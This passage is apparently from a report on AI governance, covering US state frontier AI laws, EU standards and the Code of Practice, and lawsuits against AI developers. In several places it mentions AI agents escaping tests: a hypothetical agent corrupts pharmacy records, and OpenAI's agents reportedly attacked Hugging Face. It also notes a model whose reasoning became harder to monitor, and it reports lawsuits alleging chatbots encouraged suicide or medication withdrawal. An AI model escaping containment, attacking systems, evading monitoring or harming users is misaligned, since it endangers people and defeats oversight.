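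Similar frontier safety laws are also weak evidence that lawmakers agree on the rest of AI policy. Megan Stokes of the trade group CCIA told Capitol News Illinois that her worry about conflicting laws extends to chatbots, education and therapy, and that compliance costs would hurt startups. She may well be right about those subjects, but the heaviest duties in SB 53 and its copies, like those in the FRONTIER Act, fall on companies far larger than a startup.

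The states also defend variety in rules only up to a point. Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, reports that Illinois's governor signed SB 315 as part of a push for a state-led national framework. Yet SB 315 bars Illinois's cities from regulating frontier models, and SB 53 overrides similar local rules in California. Both legislatures evidently think there can be too many rule-makers, and they disagree with Congress mainly about how many there should be.

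US car emissions law is a compromise between one national rulebook and fifty state ones. Federal law allows California to set stricter standards than the national ones, and other states may adopt California's standards if they copy them exactly. Manufacturers therefore face at most two sets of rules. Congress could do the same for frontier AI, which would keep a second centre of policymaking while limiting the paperwork. However, the second centre's mistakes would matter more, as the copied gaps in the current laws suggest.

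### What outsiders and employees can file

Members of the public can report a critical safety incident to each of the three states. The reporting form covers the date, a short description, whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of the model, and why it meets the legal definition. An outside researcher who has found a dangerous capability but no incident will struggle to explain how the finding meets that definition. The state offices must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review those from the public. None of the laws gives outsiders a right to sue a developer for breaking its safety duties, and incident reports are exempt from public records requests.

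Employees have stronger rights in California and Illinois. Staff whose job involves the risk of critical safety incidents can report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager. In Illinois, they can also report to the emergency management agency. Their employer may not punish them for reporting or use a contract to silence them. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give the person who made the report monthly updates. Unlike Illinois, California lets courts award legal fees to employees who win, and requires the employer to prove with clear and convincing evidence that it had another reason for punishing them.

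These protections cover a narrow group. An engineer who works on a model's speed and notices a cover-up may not qualify, although general whistleblower laws may still help. Employees in New York must rely on those general laws because the RAISE Act no longer has its own protections.

In the EU, companies that build products on a general-purpose model can file a complaint with the AI Office if they think the model's provider has broken the rules. There is also a complaint tool for individuals and organisations. Employees can report confidentially to the AI Office, and since August 2026 the EU's whistleblower directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act.

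### What would settle the question

On the evidence so far, the three states have converged on the same concepts and thresholds but differ in their deadlines, audits and penalties. The EU shares the general approach but covers more models and can impose far larger fines. Developers face duplication, but they can apparently obey any of the four laws without breaching another, which weakens the case for displacing these particular state laws. The case for states as laboratories is also weaker, because the same few companies operate under all three state laws. If developers send every report within 72 hours to satisfy New York and Illinois, nobody will learn how well California's 15-day deadline would have worked alone.

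The strongest evidence for a single rulebook would be two duties that a developer could not both meet. Such a conflict is most likely to arise in New York, whose office can write new regulations and add reporting requirements without new legislation. The other states would have to change their statutes to match. Trade groups could also strengthen their case by publishing what a frontier developer spends on complying in each additional state, separate from the cost of rules on chatbots or hiring.

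The states' own reports will help, but slowly. California's first summary of incidents is due from 1 January 2027, New York's a year later and Illinois's by January 2029. Each will contain only anonymous totals, so a difference between two states could mean that developers interpret the laws differently or that the reports cover different periods. If the states gave each incident a shared reference number, readers could see which incidents were reported to all three states and which to only one.

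The 2027 legislative sessions will provide an earlier test of whether states arrive at the same rules. If new states adopt California's definitions and add only a few duties, as Illinois did, developers can keep using one framework and one incident report. If several states write their own definitions of a critical safety incident, a company may have to investigate the same event under several definitions in the first three days, and the trade groups' complaint will become much harder to dismiss.

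## How standards bodies turn safety research into requirements

The AI Act requires providers of the riskiest general-purpose models to test them with standardised protocols that reflect the state of the art, but it doesn't contain any. The three state laws also leave the choice of tests to the developer. Somebody has to decide how many attempts a model gets at a task, what counts as success and what score is too high. Legislators often leave such details to standards bodies.

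A technical standard describes a product, process or test in enough detail for different people to apply it in the same way. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) share a subcommittee on AI, SC 42. Their European counterparts, CEN and CENELEC, set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. All four organisations are private, and their members are national standards bodies. Faveri and colleagues mention a dataset of more than 1,400 standards on AI and related subjects. They class standards as soft law, meaning rules that are not binding in themselves.

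### From proposal to publication

The international and European procedures are similar until publication. In the European procedure, the Commission then decides whether the standard will have legal effect.

| Stage | ISO/IEC | JTC 21, for a standard under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Two-thirds of the participating countries that vote must agree, and at least four or five must promise experts | The Commission sends a request, which CEN and CENELEC can accept or refuse |
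| Drafts | A working group writes the text and the national bodies comment on it | A working group writes the text while Commission officials observe |
| Enquiry | National bodies have 12 weeks to vote and comment; two-thirds of participating countries must approve, with no more than a quarter of all votes against | National bodies have 12 weeks to vote and comment; the public can comment through them |
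| Final vote | Eight weeks, with the same majorities | A formal vote, in which larger countries have more weight |
| Publication | Countries can adopt the standard or ignore it | National bodies must adopt the standard and withdraw any that conflict with it |
| Citation | None | The Commission assesses the standard and may cite it in the EU's Official Journal |

National bodies appoint the experts, so a company or university has no vote of its own. Some organisations can take part without voting. JTC 21 has 17 partner and liaison organisations that can comment on drafts, according to adamleonsmith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. In its February 2026 reply to an inquiry by the EU's Ombudsman, the European Commission listed seven officials who attend as observers, five of them from the AI Office. They can explain the law but do not draft or vote.

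EU law also gives a special role to four organisations that represent small businesses, consumers, environmental groups and trade unions. The Commission pays them to take part in standards work of all kinds. The consumer group ANEC receives about €1.37 million a year and the European Trade Union Confederation about €366,000. They still say the length and cost of the process are among their main difficulties. A large company can pay an engineer to attend meetings for three years much more easily than a charity can.

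### One requirement from the Act to the Official Journal

Article 17 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. For example, a company that sells software for screening job applicants must have written procedures for testing it before, during and after development, and must specify how often it tests. The quality management requirement was the first in the Act to get a harmonised standard, EN 18286.

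1. On 22 May 2023, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on high-risk systems. It later amended the request to match the final Act.
2. The Commission considered whether an existing international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, would do, and decided that it would not.
3. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts for the Act. They found problems with how detailed the technical requirements were and how the standards fitted together.
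4. National bodies voted and commented on the draft of EN 18286 between 30 October 2025 and 22 January 2026.
5. The formal vote closed on 11 June 2026, according to CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a catalogue entry for the standard. CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July.
6. The Commission cited it in the Official Journal on 14 October, as Digital Policy Alert records.

The process took almost three years and five months, including nearly a year after the draft was ready for public comment.

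The Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001 because its purpose and concept of risk differ from the AI Act's. ISO defines risk as the effect of uncertainty, which may be good or bad for the organisation, whereas the Act defines it as the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity. A company that uses AI for hiring could therefore manage its own commercial risks well under the ISO standard while neglecting the applicants its system rejects. International standards can save time, but a regulator can't assume that one will meet the law's requirements.

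The citation triggers the AI Act's presumption of conformity, so authorities assume that the recruitment company meets Article 17 if it follows EN 18286, as Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) explains. They can still check whether the company followed the standard. The company may instead prove its compliance in another way, but this is likely to be harder and less certain.

The presumption is narrow because EN 18286 covers how a provider organises its work, not whether the recruitment software is accurate or secure, which other standards cover. If a member state or the European Parliament thinks a cited standard falls short of the law, it can object, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation.

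### Late standards and a later law

The other standards are further behind. The draft on cybersecurity was due out for comment by 27 August 2025 but went out on 7 May 2026, according to the catalogue entry for CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*. The draft on risk management, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), also reached that stage only in May. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre warned in 2024 that writing a standard from scratch can take a long time because many groups have to agree on it.

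In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC tried to speed up the development of standards. They announced in *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) that a draft could skip the formal vote if the enquiry approved it, with comments held over for the next version. They also planned to have a smaller group finish the most delayed drafts. According to the law firm CMS, several committee members warned that this could undermine consensus. EN 18286 apparently went through a formal vote anyway.

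In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the duties for high-risk systems. Virkkunen said that "standards, specifications and guidelines" had to be ready first, as TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027* reported. The final law took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the duties would have begun. It delayed the duties for uses such as hiring by 16 months, to December 2027, and those for AI in products such as medical devices by a year, to August 2028.

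Late standards were probably not the only reason for the delay. TRT World also mentions lobbying by American and European technology companies and concerns from Washington. The Act does not require companies to use standards, so the duties could legally have applied without them. The Commission could also have written its own technical rules, called common specifications, but in February it told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do so at that stage.

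The delay will have effects after 2027. Legal 500 explains that a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt unless its design later changes significantly. A recruitment tool that goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore escape the duties for years. (Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.)

Late standards may also give companies a reason to drag out committee work if they think legal duties will be postponed until the standards are ready. There's no evidence that any company did this. Legislators reduced the incentive by setting fixed dates for the duties to start, whether or not the remaining standards are ready.

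### A code written in place of standards

The Commission's request to CEN and CENELEC covers only high-risk systems. The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, which left too little time to write standards for them, so the Act provided for a code of practice.

The AI Office appointed thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs, many of them academics, to write the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. More than 1,000 participants, including developers, researchers, copyright holders and civil society groups, could comment on successive drafts. Work began in September 2024, and the final text appeared on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks after the deadline in the Act. The process took less than ten months, roughly a quarter of the time EN 18286 took. The drafters could move faster because they did not have to win a vote of national bodies.

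The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The last applies only to models with systemic risk, and turns the Act's broad duties into steps such as writing a safety framework and setting risk tiers. By August 2025 the signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

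Under the Act, only companies that follow a harmonised standard are presumed to comply, although some commentators say the same of companies that sign the Code. Until a harmonised standard is available, providers can rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance. A company that does not sign has to show the Commission by other adequate means that it complies. The Commission also takes commitments under the Code into account when it sets fines.

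Meta is still subject to the Act, but it has to make its own case for how it complies. This gives companies a fairly strong reason to sign the Code, but it also pressures the drafters to keep the Code mild enough for companies to accept.

### How standards gain force in other ways

Governments can require a standard when they buy software. Faveri and colleagues distinguish this "power of the purse" from the "power of the pen", which covers laws and regulations. If a health ministry makes a testing standard a condition of a tender, every bidder has to follow it, even in a country with no AI law.

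Private contracts can also turn a standard into a requirement. A bank could require a developer to follow a security standard and sue for breach if the developer did not. An insurer could use the same standard to decide which developers get the lower premiums that Brundage suggested. A court may also treat compliance with a standard as evidence of reasonable care.

In some American states, standards can also become binding through developers' own safety frameworks. California, New York and Illinois require these frameworks to cover ten topics, including how the developer incorporates national and international standards and industry best practices. A developer could say that it uses very few, but a promise to follow a particular testing standard would be enforceable, like the rest of the framework.

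The main federal body in this area is CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It tests models under voluntary agreements with developers and helps write guidance. In early 2026, NIST published draft guidance on automated benchmark tests, and CAISI began an initiative on standards for AI agents. These documents are voluntary, but state laws and government contracts could make them influential.

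The Frontier Model Forum is an industry group that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the next year. It publishes reports on topics such as capability tests and safety frameworks, and its members have agreed to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. It can document its members' practices faster than a standards committee can agree on a standard. However, when a law refers to industry best practices, the companies that must follow it are also helping to define what it requires through the Forum.

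### Expertise or self-regulation

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman in 2025 that a few large companies dominate the writing of AI standards. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the committee's minutes, and to make consultants disclose their clients.

The Commission replied that standards need technical expertise, much of which is in industry. It also cited a survey in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. In an earlier answer to the campaigners, the European Commission (2025) said that far more fundamental rights groups were taking part than in standards work for other product safety laws. An organisation for small businesses, not a large technology company, leads the working group responsible for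 EN 18286.

The survey is weak evidence against the complaint. The Commission did not give separate figures for each group, and an "independent" expert may be a consultant with industry clients. The results are on a platform that requires a login, and the Commission says it holds no official statistics on participation. Even good figures would show only who belongs to the committee, and two engineers who write the drafts may have more influence than ten charities that attend occasionally.

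The Commission also rejected applying the rules for its own expert groups, because those rules ban conflicts of interest and would exclude AI companies. That is a good argument against the ban but not against disclosure, since a committee could publish each expert's employer and still let every expert take part.

Finished standards are now easier to obtain than the records of how committees wrote them. In March 2024, the European Court of Justice found an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards, which companies normally have to buy (Euronews, 2024). The Commission argues that this ruling does not cover drafts or minutes, because they have no legal effect. In an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the European Ombudsman pointed out that the Court had not decided this question. On 27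 November, the Ombudsman asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent, but she cannot compel it to.

Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, argues that the Code leaves important value judgements to providers. The Code specifies when a provider must give an explanation, but it leaves the provider a lot of freedom over what to include and what counts as an adequate justification. As a result, some of these judgements look like technical details.

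One of Martino Lena's examples comes from the system card for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. When Astra refused a task in a test of dangerous capabilities, OpenAI assumed the model could have done the task and counted the refusal as a success. This choice is cautious because it risks overestimating the model rather than missing a danger. Martino Lena thinks it is defensible, but the system card doesn't identify it as a value judgement. The card also reports that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor, and OpenAI released the model anyway. Better science could measure this loss of monitorability more precisely but couldn't determine how much is acceptable.

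She proposes that the AI Office own a public taxonomy of the points in a model's life where providers have to make such judgements. Each provider would record what it decided at each point and the principles behind the decision. The Office could then compare providers, notice which ones made consistently unusual decisions and challenge their reasons. The next revision of the Code could introduce the taxonomy without setting a single right answer.

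The taxonomy would be a useful improvement, especially for comparing system cards that currently describe similar tests in different ways. It would not prevent bad decisions, because a provider could record a reckless choice and still go ahead with it. Providers might also learn to fill in the entries with standard phrases. The taxonomy would work best for choices that recur with every model, such as how to score refusals, and less well for one-off commercial decisions, such as whether to give a particular government laboratory early access. Once the Office could see that most providers scored refusals the same way, a standards committee could consider making that method compulsory.

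### What a committee can use

Standards committees have to write requirements that companies can follow, so even a paper that convincingly shows a common test is misleading may be of little use to them. The Commission's checklist for harmonised standards requires tests to be reproducible and wording to leave no room for arbitrary choices. Researchers can help by supplying a test method, a threshold or replacement wording.

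Suppose that a model attempts 100 dangerous tasks, completes 40, fails 30 and refuses 30. If refusals count as failures, its score is 40%. If the tester leaves them out, the score is 40 out of 70, or about 57%. If they count as successes, it is 70%. A standard that required extra safeguards at 50% without saying how to count refusals would let the developer avoid those safeguards by counting refusals as failures. The table shows how a researcher could turn this finding into something a committee can use.

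| Form | Example |
|---|---|
| Test method | Give the model each task ten times with the same instructions and tools. Record completions, failures and refusals separately. Repeat the refused tasks on a version of the model without refusal training. |
| Threshold | Require extra safeguards if the model scores 50% or more when refusals count as successes. |
| Replacement wording | Replace "The provider shall take refusals into account" with "The provider shall count a refusal as a success unless a repeat test without refusal training shows that the model cannot complete the task." |

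The test method is the easiest of the three to support with research, because another laboratory can repeat it and compare the results. A threshold also depends on how much risk people are willing to accept. A researcher can show, for example, that models scoring above 50% give amateurs much more help than models scoring below it, but the committee or the legislature still has to decide how much help to allow.

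Researchers can save a standards committee work by proposing replacement wording for a draft. Standards bodies usually collect comments on a form with columns for the clause, the problem and the proposed change. If a researcher writes only that the clause on refusals is too weak, the editors have to devise a fix, whereas national bodies can accept or reject a proposed sentence. Researchers should send their wording during the enquiry or earlier, because the final vote usually leaves room only for editorial corrections. If the committee uses the fast track, even a good comment may have to wait for the next version.

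## What courts add through liability and constitutional review

Standards committees try to prevent harm, whereas courts usually act after somebody has sued. In a liability case, a judge or jury decides whether a developer must pay for harm its model caused. In a constitutional case, a judge decides whether a legislature had the power to make a rule.

Most liability suits against AI developers so far concern chatbots and their users' mental health, not the catastrophes that frontier safety laws address. The suits still matter for frontier policy because they raise questions a court would also face after a larger accident, such as whether a model counts as a product.

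### A negligence claim, step by step

Suppose an AI agent escapes from a developer's test and corrupts a pharmacy chain's prescription records, and a customer falls ill after taking the wrong dose. To win a negligence suit against the developer, she has to prove the four elements that Darrow, a legal technology company, lists in its guide to such claims.

1. Duty: The developer owed her a duty to take care. It might reply that it had never dealt with her, but earlier reports of agents escaping from tests would make it hard to call this kind of harm unforeseeable.
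2. Breach: The developer fell below the standard of care, so it was less careful than a reasonable developer would have been.
3. Causation: She would have been unharmed if the developer had taken that care, and the link between the two is not too remote. The developer might blame the pharmacist who failed to check the dose.
4. Damage: She suffered an injury that the law recognises. If the pharmacist had caught the mistake, she would have no claim, so even an alarming near miss may never reach a court.

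Courts can use documents from other centres of policymaking to decide whether a developer breached its duty of care. If a large developer let its test agents reach the internet when every other large developer cut theirs off, a jury would probably hold that against it. But following the industry's custom is not a complete defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held a tugboat company responsible for barges lost in a storm because its tugs had no working radios for weather reports, although few tug companies supplied them. The court recognised that a whole industry may be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. This could easily happen in an industry with only a handful of companies.

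A published safety framework can help either side. If the developer had promised to monitor every test but did not monitor this one, the customer could argue that the developer knew of a precaution and skipped it. If the developer kept its promise, it could cite that as evidence of care. Breaking a company policy is not automatically negligent, since a company may promise more than the law requires. Still, the risk of having its promises quoted in court gives a developer another reason to keep its framework vague.

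Bowen Wan's parents cite the Model Spec, OpenAI's public rulebook for its models, in their wrongful death lawsuit against the company, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. They allege that ChatGPT planned how their daughter, who had epilepsy, could stop taking her medication over about 25 days, and that she died two days after her last dose. The Model Spec makes refusing to reproduce copyrighted text a firm rule that users cannot override, but gives less authority to its guidance on medical advice. The parents argue that OpenAI knew how to build a firm limit and should have built one for prescriptions.

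A technical standard works much like custom, but can be more persuasive because it describes the expected precaution precisely. Meeting the standard would help the developer, but might not be enough if the developer knew of a danger the standard did not cover.

Statutes can matter most because, under a doctrine called negligence per se, breaking a safety law can itself establish a breach of duty if legislators meant the law to protect people like the plaintiff from the kind of harm that occurred. In California, the violation creates a presumption of breach that the defendant can rebut. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) reports that four of the eight cases in one motion against OpenAI rely on this doctrine. All four cite California's ban on deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide, and one also cites the state's manslaughter law.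 Courts may hesitate to apply criminal laws written for people to a chatbot's output.

A plaintiff relying on SB 53, California's frontier AI law, would struggle to prove that a missing document or report caused an injury. Causation would be easier to prove if the developer had published a specific precaution and then failed to take it.

### How product liability differs

Product liability depends on whether the product was defective, regardless of how careful the company was. A developer that had run every customary test could therefore defeat a negligence claim and still lose on product liability.

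California courts have two tests for a defective design. Under the first, a design is defective if the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the second, the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, and the company must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The second test probably suits AI models better, because few consumers know how safe a model should be. It also puts the burden of proof on the company, which has most of the data.

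Strict product liability traditionally covers products but not services. OpenAI's filings call ChatGPT a "software based service", according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). If a court agreed, the strict product liability claims would fail, though negligence claims could continue. Some courts also require a physical injury. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes how a federal judge applying New York law dismissed addiction claims against the gambling company DraftKings because they did not involve one.

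### Garcia v. Character Technologies

In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, its two founders and Google over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. She alleged that he had become addicted to a chatbot that played a *Game of Thrones* character, and that its replies encouraged him to die by suicide.

Judge Anne Conway ruled on the defendants' motion to dismiss the case in May 2025. At that stage, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true and asks whether they would amount to a valid legal case. The ruling therefore did not establish why Setzer died. Conway decided that:

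- Garcia had adequately alleged a duty of care, because releasing the app created a foreseeable risk that the companies could control.
- The app was a product to the extent that the claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app", as Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* quotes her.
- The company could assert its users' right to receive speech, but she was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech, according to the Free Speech Center at MTSU.
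- Garcia could proceed against Google on the theory that it had made a component of a defective product.
- Garcia could not proceed with a claim that the companies had intentionally inflicted emotional distress.

MLex more accurately described the question of whether large language models are speech as unanswered, with Character.AI still able to gather evidence for its side. Courthouse News overstated the ruling by reporting that Conway had found that the models are not speech.

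Some lawyers reject the distinction between an app's design and its content. Eric Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, argued that app design is a form of expression, and that nobody can discuss the defects without discussing what the app does. His objection is stronger when the alleged defect is the chatbot's choice of words than when it is a missing button for reporting problems. Goldman also worried that the ruling on Google could make a developer strictly liable for every product that others build on its model. Developers might then stop letting other companies build on their models, which would leave the market to a few large firms.

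The defendants agreed to settle in January 2026. The court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or ask to reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* reports that they also settled four other cases. No jury heard Garcia's evidence. Other judges may find Conway's reasoning persuasive but do not have to follow it.

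### Raine and the suits against OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that they allege ChatGPT isolated him from his family and became his "suicide coach". OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had shown signs of risk for years before using it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). The company also blamed his "misuse" of the product, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*.

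On 3 February, the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) grouped *Raine* with eleven other cases. OpenAI supported this and Matthew Raine opposed it. Coordination lets one judge manage similar cases from different counties, which prevents conflicting rulings but lets one judge's mistake affect every case. The order paused the cases until a trial judge took over. It did not decide whether ChatGPT caused any of the deaths.

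The table sets out other important suits against OpenAI and how far each has got, as of early December 2026.

| Case | What the plaintiffs allege | What a court has decided |
|---|---|---|
| Doe (stalking) | OpenAI restored a dangerous user's account after its own system had flagged him | The account had to stay locked for about three weeks, and OpenAI had to hand over chat logs |
| Soelberg's estate | ChatGPT fed a man's delusions before he killed his mother and himself | The case can continue alongside a state case over his mother's death |
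| Florida State University shooting | ChatGPT encouraged or helped a gunman who killed two people | No known ruling on OpenAI's motions to dismiss |
| Eight state attorneys general | OpenAI falsely presented ChatGPT as safe and misused children's data | No known ruling |

In the stalking case, the complaint quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions* (2026) alleges that OpenAI's safety system flagged the man for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity and deactivated his account, and that an employee restored it the next day. If this is true, the safety system's record makes it hard for OpenAI to argue that the danger was unforeseeable. But a company that never monitored its users would have had no such record. Courts therefore need to be willing to treat a failure to monitor as carelessness, or liability could discourage monitoring.

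The same case shows how quickly a court can act in an emergency. Judge Harold Kahn ordered the account locked four days after the woman sued, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. OpenAI said it had already suspended the account the day before she filed.

The two cases over Soelberg's murder-suicide will proceed in separate courts. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that the federal judge let both continue because encouraging a man to harm himself is a different issue from encouraging him to harm someone else. The two courts could therefore examine the same ChatGPT conversations and reach different conclusions.

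The Florida shooting cases are probably the most relevant to catastrophic misuse. OpenAI argues that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn (Curley, 2026, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). It also denies that ChatGPT is a product (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). The plaintiffs amended their claims, and OpenAI again asked the court to dismiss them on or shortly before 25 November (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*). A developer could make similar arguments if a criminal used its model to build a weapon.

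The eight attorneys general "did not wait for federal artificial intelligence rules", according to *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026). They sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws, so the main question is whether the company misled people, and a broken safety promise can be a large part of the case. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) mentions an unfulfilled pledge to devote more computing power to safety research. The suits also cite the July incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Iowa has a separate claim about how OpenAI tests agents.

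Among other remedies, the states want OpenAI to stop developing self-improving models unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values, according to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026). A judge who granted this would in effect set frontier AI policy for the whole country, because OpenAI cannot train a separate model for a single state. Many judges would think such an order goes well beyond consumer protection.

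The closest thing to a verdict on AI liability comes from a social media case. In March 2026, a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent for designing addictive features, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*. The judge upheld the verdict in June, rejecting defences based on free speech and on Section 230, a federal law that shields websites from liability for what other people post. Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation* stresses that her reasoning rested on the platforms' design, not their content. Section 230 should protect AI developers even less, because a chatbot generates its own replies. Meta expects a higher court to overturn the ruling.

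### What discovery and experts can bring out

A liability suit can uncover information that a developer has not published. In discovery, each side can demand relevant documents and question witnesses under oath. The customer in the pharmacy example could ask for the test logs, records of earlier near misses, and messages in which engineers discussed whether to isolate the agent. Other overseers often depend on what the developer reports, so discovery is one of the few ways to check those reports.

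The public may see only some of the documents produced in discovery. According to OpenAI's (2025) post on the litigation, the company filed Adam Raine's chat transcripts under seal, but his family later chose to keep only selected parts secret. A settlement can also end discovery before anyone explains the documents at trial. But court documents can reach other policymaking centres while a case continues. Garcia (2025) included filings from her lawsuit as exhibits to her US Senate testimony.

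Technical evidence usually reaches a jury through expert witnesses. In federal court, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires the side that calls an expert to show that, more likely than not, the testimony will help the jury, rests on enough facts or data, uses reliable methods and applies them reliably to the case. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a dispute over whether a drug caused birth defects, the Supreme Court listed factors as a guide to judging reliability, and an expert doesn't have to satisfy every one. The table applies these factors to an expert's claim that a model gave dangerous help in 60 of 200 attempts.

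| Daubert factor | What would help the expert |
|---|---|
| Testing | Another laboratory can repeat the test with the same prompts, settings and model version |
| Peer review | Independent specialists have examined the method |
| Error rate | The expert gives a margin of error (here roughly 24% to 37%) and reports how often the scorers disagreed |
| Controls | The expert wrote down the procedure and scoring rules before running the test |
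| General acceptance | Other evaluators use similar methods |

Plaintiffs could face a serious problem if a developer withdraws a model before their experts can test it. OpenAI removed GPT-4o, the model in the Wan case, from its consumer app the day after Wan died. An expert who tested a newer model would have to explain why the results are relevant to the old one. Plaintiffs may therefore need a court to order the developer to preserve the model and give their experts access.

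Even reliable research may not prove causation in an individual case. Suppose 15 in 100,000 heavy users of a chatbot harmed themselves, compared with 10 in 100,000 similar people who did not use it. The chatbot would account for about five of the 15 cases, so the chance that it caused any particular one would be about one in three. A civil plaintiff has to show that causation is more likely than not. On statistics alone, the rate among heavy users would have to be more than twice the rate among non-users, though transcripts or other evidence could strengthen an individual case.

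State courts have their own rules on expert testimony. In the California social media litigation, Judge Carolyn Kuhl allowed all but one of 11 experts to testify but barred them from discussing what the companies intended, according to Bloomberg Government's *Social Media Giants Lose Challenge to Experts Testifying on Harm*. An AI safety researcher could similarly expect to be allowed to describe what a model did, but perhaps not why its developer released it.

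### What liability can and cannot deter

Developers usually know more about their models than regulators do. The economist Steven Shavell argued in 1984 that such a gap in knowledge favours liability, because the better-informed party chooses the precautions and pays if they fail. A legislature then does not have to predict which safeguard will prevent the next accident. Liability also compensates victims, which state fines for breaking frontier AI laws do not.

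Liability deters harm only if developers expect victims to sue and win. An attacker might use several models and delete the records, so that nobody can prove which one helped. Even when it is clear which developer is responsible, it may be unable to pay for a catastrophe.

Suppose an accident has a 1% chance of happening and would do $1 trillion in harm, and the developer has assets of $100 billion. A precaution that costs $1 billion would halve the chance. It would reduce society's expected loss by $5 billion, so it is worthwhile. But the developer can lose no more than its assets, so its own expected loss would fall by only $500 million, and it would save money by leaving the precaution out.

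Compulsory insurance would help, but only up to the amount insured. In 2024, the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed that courts add punitive damages in smaller cases if the same carelessness could have caused an uninsurable catastrophe. Developers would then pay for the risk before a catastrophe left them unable to. But courts would have to estimate how likely the catastrophe had been, and liability is attractive partly because it avoids such forecasts.

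Liability is therefore best suited to fairly common harms that victims can trace to a model, such as dangerous medical advice. For a rare catastrophe, somebody needs the power to stop the model before it does harm.

### How a lawsuit changed Colorado's law without a judgment

Courts can also block the rules that legislatures write. A company can challenge a state AI law by arguing that it violates the right to free speech, burdens trade between states too heavily or conflicts with federal law.

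Colorado's AI Act, passed in 2024, required developers of "high-risk" systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, such as hiring software that unfairly rejects applicants of one race. It was due to take effect on 30 June 2026, but xAI sued on 9 April to block it. According to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, the company claimed that the Act compelled speech, burdened interstate commerce, was too vague and denied equal protection. JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* reports that xAI described developing an AI model as an "expressive act" in its complaint and objected that it would have to alter training data and system prompts to suit the state.

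The US Justice Department moved to join the case on 24 April, its first intervention in a challenge to a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The department argued that Colorado denied people equal protection by making companies prevent unintentional differences between groups while exempting some discrimination meant to increase diversity. This argument did not need a federal AI law, unlike the preemption theory in the Federal Trade Commission's proposed statement.

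Colorado rewrote the Act before any court had ruled on these claims. AI Law Wiki's *DOJ Complaint xAI Colorado May 2026* (2026) describes a replacement bill that dropped mandatory bias audits and disclosures and moved the start date to January 2027. It also reports that the federal court had paused enforcement.

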